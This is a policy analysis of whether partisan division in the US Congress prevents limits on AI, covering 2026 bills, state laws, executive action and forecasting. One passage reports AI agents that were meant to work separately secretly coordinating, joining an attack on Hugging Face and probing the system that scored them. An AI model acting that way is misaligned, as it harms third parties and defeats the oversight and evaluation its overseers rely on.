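Congress can still pass laws on partisan issues. Few issues divide the parties more than guns, yet in 2022 members of both parties voted to pass the first major gun safety law in decades. The law was narrow. It added checks on buyers under 21 but did not require background checks on every private sale.

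AI could go the same way. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would direct NIST to develop standards for tracking and controlling AI agents. The law firm Jones Walker thinks agent security may be the easiest AI issue for a divided Congress, because the bill treats it as ordinary cybersecurity. But NIST standards are usually voluntary unless another law requires companies to follow them, so the bill might not restrain anyone by itself.

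### Agreement that produces no law

After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed background checks for gun sales online and at gun shows. Nearly 90% of Americans supported their bill, according to *How the Threat of Being "Primaried" Creates Gridlock in Congress* (Singer, 2025). It got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

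Singer blames party primaries, in which a legislator who compromises can lose to a challenger from the same party. He works for Unite America, which campaigns to change primaries, so he has a reason to emphasize them. Another explanation is that opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to base their vote on the issue. Both explanations could be true, since voters who care strongly about one issue have the most influence in low-turnout primaries.

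Most adults want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but before the summer's incidents few voters named AI as a top issue. Support for background checks on gun buyers has the same weakness. But no large group of voters opposes AI safety tests with anything like the commitment of gun owners, so the opposition depends more on companies, donors and the President.

Leaders can also stop a bill that has enough votes. Singer mentions the immigration reform of 2013, which passed the Senate with support from both parties but never got a House vote. The same happened to the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024. In September 2026, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, thought a bill on AI models and one requiring a kill switch had enough support to pass. "It's very much a leadership issue," he said, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress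 are not rushing* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson had largely deferred to the White House. A Democrat will replace him as Speaker in January, which removes this obstacle.

Bipartisan agreement on AI has already failed to produce a law. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group set up by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it. Congress did little with the recommendation, even though the parties were not far apart on AI at the time. Asked about AI in September 2026, Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other things Congress had failed to do and then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

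Partisan division therefore can't be the only reason Congress hasn't limited AI. Keeping the issue bipartisan would remove one obstacle, but supporters of restraint would still have to make legislators fear the consequences of doing nothing.

### Whether alarming events unite the parties

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 supports his claim. Eight of the 35 salient issues in Binder's data for 2001–02 came directly from the attacks, and Congress and the President acted on all eight. Their unity didn't extend to the other 27 issues, and they deadlocked on just under half of those.

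Crises also seem to unite the parties more on rescue than on regulation. In 2008 a Republican President and a Democratic Congress agreed to bail out the banks. Two years later, Democrats rewrote the rules for the financial industry with very little Republican support. The parties agreed on Covid-19 relief and then fought over masks and lockdowns. A limit on AI developers would restrict an industry, so it is closer to the 2010 financial rules than to the bailout.

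Two events in 2026 suggest how the parties respond to alarming news about AI. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in late July, and METR, an AI research organization, published an independent assessment on 26 August. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the system that scored their work operated.

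The best-known official responses came from both parties and were similar. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, called OpenAI "reckless" and sent it 16 questions. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote separately to ask about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*). Chris Van Hollen, also a Democrat, wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information about the models (Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

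On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving the company. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, most of them Democrats and only a handful Republicans. The two parties had similar numbers of members, so the imbalance reflects a difference in how they responded.

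The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* names a varied group of Republicans who joined in: Hawley, Ted Cruz, Nathaniel Moran and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida congresswoman who wanted a special session on AI. Cruz had led the push for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but now pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Democrats weren't unanimous either. One senior committee member told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

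Concrete incidents seem to unite the parties more than warnings do. The attack had already happened, so a politician could demand the facts without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. Coxon's warning was a prediction, and Trump dismissed such predictions as a hoax within a week. But the letters from Hawley, Blumenthal and Van Hollen all came in the week of Coxon's announcement, so we can't cleanly separate reactions to the attack from reactions to the warning.

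Democrats also had more reason to speak up in September regardless of the event. They were out of power with an election eight weeks away, and demanding action put pressure on Republican leaders. A Republican who demanded action was criticizing his or her own party.

The parties cooperated more as this imbalance grew. On 12 September, the day that Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate Republican leader, talked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar about a bill they were writing on catastrophic risks. Klobuchar said it should require developers to have government experts test their models. Thune spoke more generally of "guardrails" that wouldn't harm the country's position in the AI race. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a kill-switch measure. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and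 Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill.

Thune is probably the most important of these Republicans, because senators who would hesitate to follow Hawley may follow a party leader. If he backed compulsory testing, he could bring more than the four Republican votes needed to end a filibuster. But by 4 December none of this had produced a binding federal limit. Johnson had said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House left for six weeks soon after Coxon's warning. The short calendar makes it hard to tell whether the alarm was too weak or badly timed.

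Alarming scenarios seem to divide voters less than they divide politicians. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a mid-September Politico survey in which 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats said they would stop if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. But the question was about what respondents would do themselves, and someone who would stop voluntarily might still oppose a law requiring everyone to stop.

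### Restraint without Congress

State laws are the clearest reason to doubt that deadlock in Congress would prevent AI restraint. Democratic state governments have already passed several laws on frontier developers. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's announcement, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, and OpenAI supported it.

If AI restraint became a Democratic issue, that might even help it in states like California, where a Democratic governor who hopes to become President would gain from leading on it. Deadlock in Washington would also leave state laws in force, and in practice those laws can affect users nationwide.

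However, states can require audits and reports much more easily than they can slow development. A company that faced a pause in California could train its models in Texas. The Constitution also bars states from making treaties, so they can't negotiate a slowdown with China. A pause therefore depends on Congress much more than transparency rules do.

Lawsuits don't need a vote in Congress either. Parents can already sue over chatbots under state law. But a court usually acts only after someone has been harmed and is willing to sue. Hugging Face is an obvious potential plaintiff for the July attack, but Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, agreed to buy it. Lawsuits are even less useful against a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

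Local governments can refuse data centers, as many Ohio voters wanted in November. A single refusal usually moves the project elsewhere, so frontier developers would run short of computing power only if many places refused. Republican leaders in Washington were more willing to act on data centers than on the models themselves. In September, Johnson planned a House vote on a narrow data center bill but gave no sign of wanting broader AI regulation.

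The President can also act without Congress. The administration already sets rules for the AI that federal agencies buy, and Jones Walker points out that it needs no new law to do so. A President who favored restraint could refuse to buy models that had not passed outside safety tests. A company could avoid the rule by giving up federal business, but many would rather have their models tested. But more ambitious orders often fail in court. The Miller Center's examples include Barack Obama's plan to cut power plant emissions and Joe Biden's vaccine requirement for workers.

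Even a deadlocked Congress can investigate. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The request isn't binding, but from January Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena documents and testimony. Subpoenas could make it harder for companies to hide another incident like the Hugging Face attack, but they don't limit what companies build.

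### How long a one-party measure lasts

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers to report safety-test results for their most powerful models. The reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold the FRONTIER Act uses. Trump could rescind the order without a vote in Congress, and he did so on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

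A statute is harder to reverse, even when only one party supported it. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, in 2010 without Republican votes. Trump tried and failed to repeal it in his first term, while Republicans held both chambers. A party that wants to repeal an AI law would usually have to get past the same filibuster that makes such laws hard to pass. It could still weaken the law by cutting its enforcement budget or appointing officials who rarely enforce it.

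Supporters of restraint who can't win Republican votes must therefore choose between executive orders, which are easy to issue but also easy to cancel, and a federal statute that may never pass. State laws fall between the two, since they can outlast a change of President, but a state can still retreat under pressure from industry and the federal government, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI Act.

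Durability matters more for some limits than for others. If a reporting rule ends after two years, the government keeps what it learned about the models of that period. After a two-year pause, developers may quickly make up much of the lost progress, because research and chip production will have continued. But if AI is advancing quickly, even a pause that short could give researchers time to improve safety methods before the next generation of models.

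### How forecasts of AI progress treat politics

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, assumes in its 2026 forecasts that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible. It deliberately leaves out political limits, which is reasonable for studying a technical question but means the forecasts aren't unconditional predictions.

Even without new laws, companies could agree to develop AI more slowly than is technically possible. After Coxon's announcement, Anthropic said it was interested in working with the industry on the pace of new releases. An agreement to slow down would be fragile, since each company could gain by breaking it.

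Politics can speed up development too. The White House framework of March 2026 pairs protections for electricity customers with faster permits for data centers. Without faster permits, the pace attributed to technical factors might be slower. Some limits, such as reporting duties, would hardly slow a developer. Even if partisanship is the reason there is no federal law, its effect on the pace of AI might be small.

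A forecaster who wants to account for politics needs to estimate the probability of a federal limit on AI. Lawyers who advise companies have published their expectations, but the two sources cited here don't give probabilities. The National Law Review says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election campaign, and that a comprehensive law may stay out of reach unless there is a major AI incident. It considers children's online safety and limits on chip exports the most likely to pass. Jones Walker thinks Congress is unlikely to enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature.

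A forecasting question also has to specify what counts. If it covers "any federal AI law", a ban on companion chatbots for minors would be enough for a yes, even though such a ban would hardly affect frontier development. A more useful question would be whether a binding rule on training or releasing frontier models will be in force by a certain date.

### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows when partisan coding matters. Let *p* be the chance that a limit has partisan coding, *a* the chance that it becomes law if it does, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that it becomes law is then

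*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

The table applies this to three possible federal limits before Trump's term ends in January 2029. All the inputs are made up to illustrate the method and are not estimates. The last two columns show the overall chance if the probability of partisan coding is 60% or 90%.

| Limit | Chance if partisan, *a* (%) | Chance if not partisan, *b* (%) | Overall, *p* = 60% | Overall, *p* = 90% |
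|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on chatbots for children | 30 | 50 | 38% | 32% |
| Audits of frontier developers | 5 | 20 | 11% | 6.5% |
| Pause on frontier training | 1 | 2 | 1.4% | 1.1% |

For audits, raising the chance of partisan coding from 60% to 90% lowers the chance of a law by 4.5 points, which is the 30-point change in *p* multiplied by the 15-point difference between *b* and *a*. Partisan coding makes almost no difference to the pause, because a pause is very unlikely to become law either way.

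The difference between *a* and *b* can also overstate what advocates could gain by keeping the issue bipartisan. Trump's opposition makes AI restraint more partisan and also makes a veto more likely. If advocates kept the issue from becoming partisan by recruiting Republican messengers, the veto threat would remain, and the chance of a law would rise by less than the difference in the table.

After January 2029, partisan division could even make a federal limit on AI more likely. If Democrats held the presidency and both chambers and had ended the filibuster, they might give AI restraint more priority because their voters saw it as a Democratic issue. But Curry and Lee found that majority parties rarely get their way without any help from the minority, which is a reason for caution about this scenario.

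The same method can account for politics in a forecast of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives some level of AI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date without federal limits, 45% with audits and 10% with a pause. Using the table's figures for a 60% chance of partisan coding, the 11% chance of audits lowers the forecast by 0.55 points, and the 1.4% chance of a pause lowers it by 0.56 points. On these invented numbers, politics hardly changes the forecast, because audits would barely slow AI and a pause almost certainly won't pass. A forecaster who gave a pause a 20% chance, perhaps because of a much worse incident than the Hugging Face attack, would have to lower the forecast by 8 points.
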